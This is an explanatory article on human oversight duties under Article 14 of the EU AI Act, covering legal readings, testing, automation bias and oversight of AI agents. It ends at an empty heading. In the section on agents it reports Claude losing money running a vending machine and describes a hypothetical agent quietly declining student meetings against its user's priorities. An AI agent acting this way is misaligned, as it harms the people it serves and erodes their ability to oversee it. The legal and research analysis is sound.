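# Human oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act and whether it can be tested

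## What does Article 14 require, of whom and from when?

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in 2021 and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, though many of its duties start later. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and leaves most AI systems with light duties or none. The heaviest duties apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, or that helps keep robot-assisted surgery safe.

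Article 14 requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they run. Those people must be able to follow what the system does, notice when something is wrong, and overrule or stop it. The article also addresses automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. Because of this bias, a person who is assigned to oversee a system and able to stop it may still approve whatever it produces. Whether a test could detect this depends first on what the law requires, and of whom.

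### Which systems are high-risk

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Article 6 sets out two ways such a system can be classed as high-risk.

An AI system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives examples including software that sorts CVs for recruiters, credit scoring that can prevent someone from getting a loan, and the scoring of exams. A system is also high-risk if it is either a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The Commission's example is AI in robot-assisted surgery.

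Under the third paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. This can apply to a system that performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, flags departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing the human assessment, or does preparatory work for an assessment. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. The provider itself judges whether the exemption applies. It must document its judgement, register the system, and give the documentation to an authority on request.

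The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the deadline in Article 6. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary in Mondaq, *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI*, software does not qualify for that exception just because a person, such as a recruiter, takes the final decision. Human involvement does not affect the classification because it does not change the purpose or the area for which the provider intends the system. Human oversight is instead a requirement that the law places on high-risk systems.

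In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and narrowed its definition of a safety component. A component now counts if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency, performance tuning or non-safety aspects of quality control does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. As a result, Article 14 will probably apply to fewer products.

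### Provider, deployer and overseer

The Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. The definition reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the Act, applies whether or not anyone pays for the system. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. The definition quoted by VDE, a German technical association, excludes only personal, non-professional use.

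A software company that sells a CV-sorting tool is a provider, and the retail chain that hires staff with it is a deployer. The recruiter the chain assigns to monitor the tool is the overseer. A bank that builds and uses its own credit-scoring system is both provider and deployer.

Under Article 25, a company that turns someone else's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one becomes its provider and takes on the design duties, including those for human oversight. That company may know little about how the system fails, so the Omnibus now requires the original provider to tell it about known limitations and failure modes and to give it technical access for testing and validation. The original provider is exempt only if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one.

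### The five paragraphs of Article 14

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the consolidated text as of 27 July 2026 and marks no passage as amended. The Omnibus changed a good deal of the Act, but not this article.

Under the basic rule in paragraph 1, the provider must design and develop a high-risk AI system, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that natural persons can effectively oversee it for as long as it is in use. The interface tools are the screens, alerts and controls through which the overseer interacts with the system. The duty applies at the design stage but concerns oversight of the system in use, so a review that ends at launch would not satisfy it. Lawyers disagree over whether "effectively" means that oversight must work or only that it must be possible.

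The purpose of human oversight, under paragraph 2, is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both when the deployer uses the system as intended and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. The paragraph refers in particular to risks that persist even though the provider has met the other requirements for high-risk systems, which cover risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The overseer is therefore the last safeguard. If the other safeguards work, few errors will reach the overseer, and many of those may be hard to spot.

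Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. A stop button that suffices for an exam-scoring tool will not do for a surgical robot. The measures come in two types, and the provider may use either or both:

- measures that the provider builds into the system before marketing it, where that is technically feasible, such as a screen that withholds a rejection until someone has opened the applicant's file;
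- measures that the provider identifies before marketing and that the deployer then carries out, such as a rule that a second recruiter reads a sample of the rejected CVs.

In both cases the provider identifies the measures. Paragraph 1 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it, so the provider cannot leave all the practical work to its customers, even though paragraph 3 alone would allow that.

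The fourth paragraph, the longest, lists five things the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The CV-sorting tool can illustrate most of them.

(a) Overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and to monitor its operation, so that they can detect and deal with "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". The recruiter might need to know that the tool handles foreign diplomas badly, and to be able to see if its scores have drifted since last month.

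(b) They must be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. This applies in particular to systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, such as a ranked list of applicants.

(c) They must be able to interpret the output correctly, using the available interpretation tools and methods. A score of 80 could mean a probability, a rank or a degree of similarity to past hires, and a recruiter who confuses these will misjudge people even when the tool works as intended.

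(d) They must be able to decide, in any particular situation, against using the system, and to disregard, override or reverse its output.

(e) They must be able to intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it through a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. This is trivial for a CV-sorting tool, but for a robot in the middle of an operation, reaching a safe state is an engineering problem because stopping abruptly may be the most dangerous thing it could do.

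Points (d) and (e) largely describe controls, which an inspector can find and try out, while the first three describe the overseer's thinking. The paragraph uses the same verb, "enabled", for all five and sets no figure for any of them. It does not specify what share of errors an overseer should catch, how many correct outputs an overseer may wrongly reject, or how much time an overseer should have for each case.

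Paragraph 5 contains the article's only numerical requirement. It covers remote biometric identification, the recognition of people at a distance, for example by matching faces in camera footage against a database. A deployer may take no action or decision based on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The wording is also stronger here, because the oversight measures must "ensure" this result. "Separately" could mean that the two people check the match apart from the system, or apart from each other. The difference matters in practice because a second checker who has seen the first one's verdict adds less protection than one who has not.

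The two-person rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these fields can deprive someone of their liberty, so the exception removes the safeguard where many people would most want it. Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, still imposes other checks on police, though none requires a second person to verify the match. Law enforcement authorities that use identification on recorded material may not take a decision with adverse legal effect on a person based solely on the system's output. For a targeted search, they also need authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority, in advance or within 48 hours, except for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective and verifiable facts tied to the offence. They must document every use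 in the police file.

### What the provider tells the deployer, and what the deployer must do

*Article 13* requires the provider to give the deployer instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct and clear. Their minimum content includes the human oversight measures under Article 14, along with any technical measures that help the deployer interpret the output. They must also cover the system's intended purpose, the circumstances in which its use may create risks and, where appropriate, its performance on the specific groups of people it is meant for. Article 14 intends overseers to understand the system's limitations, which they will mostly learn from these instructions or from training based on them.

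Article 13 requires the instructions to state the level of accuracy the deployer can expect and the metrics against which the provider tested and validated the system, but only to describe the human oversight measures. The instructions for a CV-sorting tool could therefore give the software's error rates, omit how many of those errors a recruiter catches, and still contain everything Article 13 lists.

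Under Article 26, deployers must use the system according to its instructions and assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". These are separate requirements because a recruiter may know the work but not the tool, or know both but have no power to overturn a ranking that a manager wants to follow. Support could reasonably include enough time for each case, though the article does not specify this.

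Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities when it carries out the oversight measures indicated by the provider. Article 26 does not limit the number of cases per hour, set a shift length or require a test of the overseer.

Several other duties in Article 26 matter for oversight because they could produce evidence of how it went:

- Deployers must monitor the system's operation on the basis of the instructions. If they have reason to think that it presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, and suspend its use.
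- They must keep the logs that the system generates automatically, so far as they control them, for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.
- They must tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps to make decisions about them, and employers must inform workers and their representatives before they bring a high-risk system into the workplace.

Banks and other financial institutions whose internal arrangements are already governed by EU financial services law meet the monitoring duty by complying with those rules.

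Dividing the duties between Articles 14 and 26 makes sense, since the provider knows the system and the deployer knows the staff. But it also leaves a gap, because the provider chooses the oversight measures before meeting most of the people who will carry them out, and the deployer picks those people for a system it did not design. Neither article expressly requires anyone to measure how well those people and the oversight measures perform together.

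The Omnibus left Articles 13 and 26 unchanged but softened Article 4, which used to oblige providers and deployers to ensure the AI literacy of their staff, roughly the skills and knowledge for making informed decisions about AI. They now have to take measures that support the development of that literacy, but need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". This change is a weak argument for requiring less competence of overseers, even though VDE's overview of deployers' duties refers to Article 4 for the competence that Article 26 demands. Article 26 is a separate duty with its own wording, and the competence that a given oversight task needs does not depend on Article 4.

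### Standards, presumption and assessment

Article 14 contains no technical specification, which is normal for EU product law. According to the European Ombudsman, such laws have since 1985 set only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission does not draft these standards but sends observers, and an annex to each standard maps the requirements of the Act to the standard's clauses. In May 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the standards for high-risk AI. The human oversight standard was still a draft in autumn 2026.

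A provider that follows such a standard gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, the presumption applies only once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to the standard, and only to the extent that the standard covers those requirements. If a standard on human oversight covered stop buttons thoroughly but barely addressed automation bias, following it would do little to show that a provider had dealt with automation bias. Providers may comply in another way, but they must then show for themselves that their system meets the requirements.

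For high-risk systems, Article 40 ties the presumption of conformity to the section that contains Article 14, while the deployer's duties in Article 26 are in the next section. On that wording, a standard can settle whether a CV-sorting tool has the right design for oversight, but not whether the retail chain has assigned a competent recruiter to oversee it. This division may become somewhat less clear, because the Omnibus instructs the Commission to request further standards that make it easier to comply with both sections and product law together.

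A conformity assessment shows, before a high-risk AI system is marketed, that it meets the Act's requirements, including Article 14. The provider therefore has to address human oversight at this stage, usually before any deployer has used the system in practice. The provider then affixes the CE marking, which *Article 3* on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines as the provider's indication that the system conforms. For products under Annex I, the assessment is part of the one that product law already requires. An outside body takes part in the assessment for some kinds of system, but not for most Annex III uses.

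### When the duties start

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. Under the original Act, it would have applied to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to products under Annex I from 2 August 2027. The Omnibus postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to its recitals, this was because the standards, national authorities and assessment arrangements were late, which would have made compliance cost more than the legislators had expected.

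The Official Journal records a European Parliament vote on the amendment on 16 June 2026 and a Council decision on 29 June. The presidents of both institutions signed the amendment on 8 July, the Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026, instead gives the adoption date as 29 May 2026.

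| System | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as CV sorting or credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under Section A of Annex I, and their safety components | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Not directly; equivalent rules in machinery law by 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use before these dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems already in use before these dates and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

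Articles 13 and 26 follow the same calendar.

The cut-off for older systems applies by type and model. According to the recitals, if one unit was lawfully on the market before the date, the provider can go on selling units of the same model with no new duties, as long as the design stays the same. A company could therefore bring out a CV-sorting tool in November 2027 and sell it to private employers for years without designing it for oversight under Article 14. Software rarely stays unchanged for long, so much will depend on what authorities regard as a significant change. For older systems intended for use by public bodies, both provider and deployer must comply by August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

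The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on how to apply Articles 8 to 15 and Article 26, which include the rules on human oversight. The guidelines should arrive in the meantime, but they were still to come in May 2026, according to *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026), a legal blog post on the classification drafts.

Article 14 may apply only in part to some products. A new paragraph in Article 2 allows the Commission to limit specific duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where a product law in Section A of Annex I already gives equal or better protection. The limitation may not reduce the overall level of protection, and the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the systems and duties concerned. The paragraph does not cover the deployer's duty in Article 26 to assign competent people.

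The Omnibus goes further for machinery, moving the EU's Machinery Regulation from Section A of Annex I to Section B, the list of product laws to which the Act applies only in small part. Article 14 therefore no longer applies directly to an AI safety component in an industrial robot. Instead, the Commission must add health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the Act's design requirements, including human oversight, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery law has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on the AI Act's harmonised standards, so a standard on human oversight would also matter for machinery. The Commission must also carry over the provisions on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, but not Article 26. The robot's maker will have to design it for oversight, but any duty to put a trained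 person with authority in charge of it will have to come from another law.

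## Must oversight work, or only be possible?

Suppose a recruiter has used a CV-sorting tool for a year. The tool displays an explanation of every score and has one button to override a score and another to halt the tool, and all of these features work. The recruiter has never pressed either button, and a few hundred good applicants have missed out on interviews because of the tool's mistakes. Whether the provider has complied with Article 14 depends on what "effectively overseen" means.

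On a capability reading, the provider has complied with Article 14. It must give the deployer information, an override and a stop function, but its compliance doesn't depend on what the recruiter achieves with them. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on penalties and AI oversight, takes this view, reading Article 14 as requiring only that "a human be able to override", not that a human be present.

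On an outcome reading, it probably has not, because oversight is meant to reduce risk and a year of oversight that caught nothing did not reduce any. Outcomes are also harder to inspect than capabilities. An inspector can check capabilities by trying the buttons, but checking outcomes requires counting the errors that the recruiter missed.

### What the wording supports

Most of the verbs favour the capability reading. In the European Commission's consolidated text, systems must be designed so that they "can be" effectively overseen, overseers must be "enabled" to do five things, and oversight "shall aim to" prevent or minimise risks, which does not require it to succeed. The drafters could have used a stronger verb, as they did for biometric identification, where the measures must "ensure" that two people have confirmed the match.

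The drafting history supports the same reading. Griesel and Matschak (2025) compared the successive drafts in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*. The European Parliament wanted deployers to give overseers the qualifications and resources needed "to ensure the effective supervision of the AI-system". The negotiators dropped that phrase but kept the duty to assign competent people, which is now in Article 26. The deployer's duty therefore covers the inputs to oversight but not its results. This is weaker evidence about the provider, whose duty kept the word "effectively".

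The word "effectively" is the main support for the outcome reading, because it would add nothing to "overseen" if an override that nobody manages to use in practice were enough. The verb "aim" is also stricter than it looks. A provider that knows its oversight measure catches almost no errors can hardly claim that the measure aims to reduce risk.

The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" gives the provider limited discretion. Parliament had wanted to attach proportionality to effective oversight itself, in paragraph 1. According to Griesel and Matschak, the negotiators moved most of it to paragraph 3, where it governs the choice of measures, and a similar phrase appears in paragraph 4, where it governs what overseers must be able to do. Nobody defined the terms, but Griesel and Matschak expect the demands to be high in general because every system concerned is high-risk. A provider can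 therefore use this wording to argue for fewer controls where the risks are smaller, but would find it much harder to argue that the controls need not work.

The best reading probably lies between the two. Saying that a system "can be effectively overseen" is like saying that ordinary drivers can stop a certain car within forty metres. This does not mean that every driver will do so every time, but establishing it requires measuring how ordinary drivers perform, not just confirming that the car has a brake pedal. Similarly, a provider does not guarantee that every recruiter at every retail chain will catch errors. It must, however, supply a tool with which competent recruiters can catch them under the working conditions it foresees, and finding out whether they can requires testing the tool with recruiters. Nobody has to comply with Article 14 before December 2027, so courts have had no breach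 to rule on, and a stricter or looser reading could still prevail.

Even the capability reading requires proof, in each case, that effective oversight was possible. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can meet the Act's record-keeping duty and still fail to support that finding. An entry that reads "approved, 14:32" shows that the recruiter clicked, but not what the screen displayed or whether anyone could have told from it that the score was wrong. On this argument, a good record does not discharge the oversight duty, but without one nobody can show that the recruiter had a real chance to intervene.

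### Article 9 and the duty to test

Article 14 does not mention testing. The best legal ground for demanding it is the duty to manage risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, the provider must identify and estimate its system's risks, adopt measures against them, and repeat this throughout the system's life. The remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be acceptable. To achieve this, the provider must first design risks out as far as is technically feasible, then, where appropriate, add "mitigation and control measures" for those it cannot eliminate. It must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

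Human oversight fits the description of a control measure closely, because Article 14 directs it in particular at risks that persist after the provider has met the other requirements. And once a provider counts oversight as risk reduction, its calculation needs a number for the overseer. Say the tool wrongly rejects 5 of every 100 suitable applicants, and the provider considers 1 in 100 acceptable. It is then relying on recruiters to catch four out of five wrong rejections. If a tool errs at rate *e* and the overseer catches a share *h* of the errors, errors get through at the rate

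*e* × (1 − *h*)

which here is 5% × (1 − 0.8) = 1%. If recruiters in fact catch only one in five, the rate is 4%, four times what the provider called acceptable. The formula is also generous to the provider, since it leaves out any good decisions by the tool that the recruiter overturns by mistake.

Article 9 also requires testing to ensure that high-risk systems comply with "the requirements set out in this Section", which include Article 14. The provider must test the system before marketing it, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. Taken literally, Article 9 requires the provider to choose a metric and a pass mark for human oversight before running the test.

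The European Commission's *Annex IV*, which lists the required technical documentation, supports this. The provider's file must contain an assessment of the oversight measures needed, the metrics used to measure compliance with the other relevant requirements of the section, and test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons. An inspector could reasonably expect to find a metric in the file's pages on Article 14.

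The provider could reply that Article 9 requires it to test the AI system, and that the paragraphs on testing do not mention the people who use the system. The provider also chooses the metric. It could require the stop function to halt the system within two seconds in 99.9% of trials, run the trials with a script, and meet this probabilistic threshold without involving any overseers. Real-world testing, which might involve overseers, is optional.

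Article 9 is also limited to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. The provider can fix a screen that makes recruiters miss errors by hiding how uncertain a score is, but it can do little if they miss errors because the retail chain allows them twenty seconds per CV. A measured catch rate does not separate the two causes, so a provider with a bad result will blame its customers.

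The provider must at least give "due consideration" to the knowledge, experience and training it can expect of the deployer, and to the likely context of use. Griesel and Matschak think a reasonable estimate would satisfy this, with no duty to investigate. They doubt that such a flexible rule suits high-risk systems.

These objections narrow the argument but do not defeat it. A trial of the stop function shows only whether that function works. If the provider assumes in its risk file that recruiters catch four errors in five, a test without recruiters cannot verify that assumption. The testing duty therefore covers any oversight measure that a provider credits with reducing risk, and if the reduction depends on people noticing errors, the test has to include people.

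A provider can avoid most of this by not counting oversight as a way of reducing risk, provided the risk is acceptable without it. The provider would still need some metric for Article 14, but an undemanding one might be enough. For many systems, it would be hard to show that the risk is acceptable without oversight. That argument would also fit poorly with the law's assumption that some risks persist after all other measures have been taken.

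None of this sets a figure for how well an overseer must perform, and neither does the rest of the Act. The accuracy figures in the instructions for use describe the system, and even for those the European Commission's *Article 15* sets no minimum beyond an "appropriate" level. Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics". That phrase could cover overseers, although the article is about the system's technical qualities. The Act's two-person rule for biometric matches sets only the number of people who must confirm a match, so two people who both confirm a false match satisfy it.

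### What effective oversight consists of

The law sets no figure for effectiveness, so researchers have tried to define it from the purpose of oversight. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take that purpose to be reducing risk. They propose four conditions for a person to reduce risk reliably, and consider each one necessary and the four together sufficient.

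- **Causal power.** The overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives only a "pseudo-option", and so does a workplace that ignores the overseer's objections as a matter of course.
- **Epistemic access.** The overseer knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and the action that would avert it. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- **Self-control.** The overseer can decide on a course of action and follow it through, which includes staying attentive. Watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles may be so dull that a normal person cannot do this.
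- **Fitting intentions.** The overseer wants to reduce the risk.

Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions together suffice for moral responsibility, so they write "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". On this view, a recruiter who lacks the power, knowledge or attention to catch a mistake cannot protect the applicant or fairly be blamed for the mistake.

The Act covers these conditions unevenly. The override, the stop function and the authority required by Article 26 support causal power, and the duties on understanding and interpretation support epistemic access. Self-control is partly covered by awareness of automation bias and the deployer's duty to support its overseers. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 addresses intentions. A recruiter whose bonus depends on how many CVs she clears per day may have everything Article 14 lists but little reason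 to check the CVs closely. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on the four conditions, acknowledges that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly. It suggests that more motivating and satisfying work would make fitting intentions more likely.

The conditions also seem to depend on one another. In an experiment about a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) compared overseers who had a meaningful choice with overseers who had none. Those without one felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These results concern how people perceived their role and are of little use for predicting how many errors they would catch, but they suggest that a pseudo-option may do harm beyond the lack of control.

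An auditor could find all four conditions in place and still not know how much harm the oversight prevents. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which came out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers, defines human oversight as a deliberate activity, assigned to particular people, with the goal of sufficiently mitigating the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. It defines the effectiveness of oversight as the "reduced likelihood of occurrence and severity of harms". This matches the outcome reading, but the paper offers it as a proposal for research and practice, not as an interpretation of the Act.

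Gaube and colleagues allow for different levels of ambition in oversight. In their example of a tool that looks for bleeding in head scans, the least demanding form is handover, where a radiologist takes over when the tool fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, she also spots inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. The most demanding form is synergy, where she relies on the tool when it is right and corrects it when it is wrong, well enough that the two together outperform either alone.

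Article 14 clearly covers error detection, since overseers must be able to detect anomalies and override outputs. It does not require synergy. But if the radiologist and the tool together did worse than the tool alone, oversight would add risk, which is hard to reconcile with paragraph 2.

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) dispute the common assumption that oversight is safest when a human approves every output. They distinguish human roles by what the human's action causes. With a human "in the loop", the process yields no decision unless she acts, whereas with a human "on the loop", the system reaches a decision by default and she can prevent, change or override it. A program that acts once someone approves looks much like one that gives someone a few seconds to veto, and they are neighbouring steps on a well-known scale of automation, but Baum and Laux consider them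 different in kind.

They use the distinction to compare two EU laws. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which many readers take to require a gate. On their account, Article 14 requires a switch and a person systematically prepared to use it. A recruiter who must approve each rejection, but does so without looking, is a necessary part of the process but not an overseer.

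One person can fill both roles, but she is then checking a process she helps run. Baum and Laux suggest two partial remedies. An independent reviewer could look at overall patterns, and a screen could show the recruiter where her judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

The law does not make this distinction so sharply. Article 14 requires two people to confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it, which is a gate. Griesel and Matschak also note that the Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI, which helped prepare the Act, listed human validation of an output before it takes effect as one form of oversight. This does not refute Baum and Laux, who do not set out to explain the Act's terms, and their point that a mandatory click is no evidence of oversight still holds.

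They partly support both answers to whether the click must achieve anything. They mainly argue that Article 14 requires a genuine capacity to intervene, but a footnote describes the question under Article 14 as whether the human "was effective as an overseer". They also define an overseer as someone positioned to reduce AI risks "substantially", and admit that this is hard to define precisely because there is no ground truth for "safe enough". Anyone who adopts the outcome reading has to set that threshold.

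### AI agents and the stop button

The two readings differ most for AI agents, which pursue a goal by taking many actions, often with tools such as email or a calendar, instead of returning one output for someone to judge. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act's approach to oversight suits agents badly because developers intend them to work largely without people.

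Most agents are AI systems under the Act, though not all are high-risk. The law firm Hogan Lovells warns that the Commission's draft classification guidelines could make many more of them high-risk. Under the draft, a general-purpose tool, such as a chatbot or an agent, counts as high-risk if its documentation does not consistently limit or exclude high-risk uses.

Gardhouse and colleagues open with a harmless example from 2025, when Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock to what employees liked. It also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and by the end of the month the machine had lost money. They stress that the failure was not a single wrong output. Having an off switch would not have helped anyone judge when to use it.

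*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with more at stake. The head of a research group lets an agent manage her correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts replies, and accepts or declines meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. Over a week, each refusal has a good reason, such as a slot that is already taken or a marginal topic. But students tend to ask at short notice, so the agent disproportionately declines meetings with students who want supervision, which she regards as a central part of her job.

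If she can reliably halt this agent at any moment and reverse any refusal, the stop and override functions are in order on the capability reading. But no single refusal gave her a reason to use them. If she approved every action herself, there would be little point in having the agent, and if she looked only at a periodic summary, the students would already have gone without supervision by the time she read it. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, she has causal power but lacks epistemic access, so the oversight fails on the outcome reading.

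An email assistant may never be high-risk, but the same thing could happen in recruitment, which is high-risk. An agent that invites applicants to interviews might offer them only slots in office hours. People who work day shifts would drop out, even though each invitation would look fine on its own.

Baum and colleagues propose doing part of the oversight before the agent acts. The person in charge writes a "normative agenda" that sets out what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which considerations should guide it where the rules don't settle what to do, and when it must hand a matter back to a human. The agent works within the agenda, and she reviews its conduct over time and revises the agenda where it fell short. The head of the research group might add that supervision requests take priority over press enquiries, and that the agent must consult her before it turns down a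 third student in one week. She can still intervene while the agent is acting, but now the agent prompts her to when the agenda requires it.

Article 14 concerns oversight while the system is in use, but rules written beforehand can still count as oversight, as Baum and Laux argue in their discussion of self-driving cars. Although nobody can correct emergency braking as it happens, a person can adjust the thresholds that trigger it. This is oversight rather than design only if she can observe how the car behaves and revise the thresholds while it remains in service.

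Baum and colleagues match their proposal to the list in paragraph 4. The overseer must be able to inspect the agent's conduct, which corresponds to monitoring under point (a). She must be able to express the agenda as reasons, which helps her interpret the agent's output under point (c). She must also be able to modify the agenda, which, together with technical limits on the agent, supports the override and stop functions in points (d) and (e). The mapping omits point (b), on automation bias. This omission matters because someone who reviews a week of plausible decisions can over-rely on an agent as easily as someone who reviews a single decision.

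The proposal also complicates how the provider and deployer divide the work. Writing the agenda would probably be the deployer's task under Article 26, but the deployer can do it only if the provider has built an agent that follows such an agenda and whose conduct can be reviewed. Baum and colleagues leave open whether a detailed agenda could count as a "substantial modification" of the system, which would make the deployer a provider under Article 25.

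They doubt that present agents meet these demands. They conclude that if high-risk agents need such oversight and nobody can yet provide it, deployment should wait. That conclusion assumes Article 14 requires oversight to work. If the article only requires oversight to be possible, a provider with adequate instructions, an override and a reliable stop button could put the same agent on the market in December 2027.

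## What does the duty to enable awareness of automation bias amount to?

The simplest way to comply with point (b) of Article 14(4) would be to add a line to the CV-sorting tool's login screen telling recruiters that people tend to trust automated rankings too much. The provider must enable overseers to "remain aware" of this tendency, and a recruiter who reads the line every morning is arguably aware of it, even if she still accepts every wrong score the tool gives her.

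### The only bias the Act names

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. Cognitive biases are systematic departures from rational judgement. Of the many that exist, the Act names only automation bias.

Other biases can distort oversight too. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person, even when the algorithm is shown to be more accurate. A recruiter with this bias would reject good rankings. Algorithm aversion may even be more common than automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?*, a 2026 study, compared participants from the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants made an identification, received AI advice and could then change their answer. In both groups, people were more likely to discount correct advice than to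 accept incorrect advice. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research, lists further problems among clinicians, who may watch a reliable system less closely over time, stop looking for unusual diagnoses once the AI has suggested a plausible one, or favour outputs that confirm what they already think.

The drafting history does not explain the choice. The clause was already in the Commission's draft of April 2021, whose recitals discussed bias but gave no example of automation bias. In an opinion that Laux and Ruschemeier quote, the European Parliament warned that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgement, referred to experiments, and called for safety by design and for oversight based on appropriate training "to overcome such automation bias". The final recitals contain no such passage, and the Act refers to awareness of the bias, not to overcoming it.

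Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that legislators may have been willing to tolerate human error as long as it does not shift decisions to the machine. But this gives providers an odd incentive. A provider worried only about point (b) could have its tool flag every score as uncertain, so that recruiters overturn more of them. The retail chain would be worse off whenever recruiters overturned a good decision, and some applicants whom the tool had rightly put forward would lose their interviews.

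### The provider's duty and the deployer's workplace

Automation bias arises while someone is using the system, at the deployer's premises and under the deployer's rules. Psychologists attribute it to many causes. Laux and Ruschemeier list the overseer's tiredness, conscientiousness, training, workload and accountability for outcomes, as well as the complexity of the task, the people around her, the interface and the information it presents. The provider controls the interface and the instructions for use, but few of the other causes.

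Yet point (b) binds only the provider, and the deployer's duties in Article 26 do not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the two articles should be read together, so that a deployer must also enable awareness as far as it controls the causes of the bias. They call this reading plausible, and the wording supports little more than that. Even on this reading, the duty would not cover some of the most useful measures, such as halving the recruiter's caseload, which might make her less biased without making her more aware of the bias.

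The causes of automation bias are also less settled than such a list suggests. The evidence is mixed even for time pressure, an obvious candidate. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, notes that people with little time depended more on automation in some earlier experiments and less in others. An inspector therefore could not treat a tight quota as proof of bias.

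Laux and Ruschemeier know of no other EU duty to make someone aware of a cognitive bias. The closest precedents they describe are efforts against racial and gender bias in courts, especially in the United States. These include reminders on the decision-maker's screen, a slower pace of work, and records of past decisions that may reveal a pattern. Most of these could be adapted to the CV-sorting tool, but they may not help, because they were designed to counter prejudice and automation bias is mainly a problem of attention. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will provide only a notice.

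Point (b) does not apply to systems that a provider exempts under Article 6(3). Someone who reviews the flags of an exempted pattern-checking tool may over-rely on them, but nobody has to warn her. Laux and Ruschemeier would let a provider claim the exemption only after checking its safeguards against point (b).

### Why a breach is hard to prove

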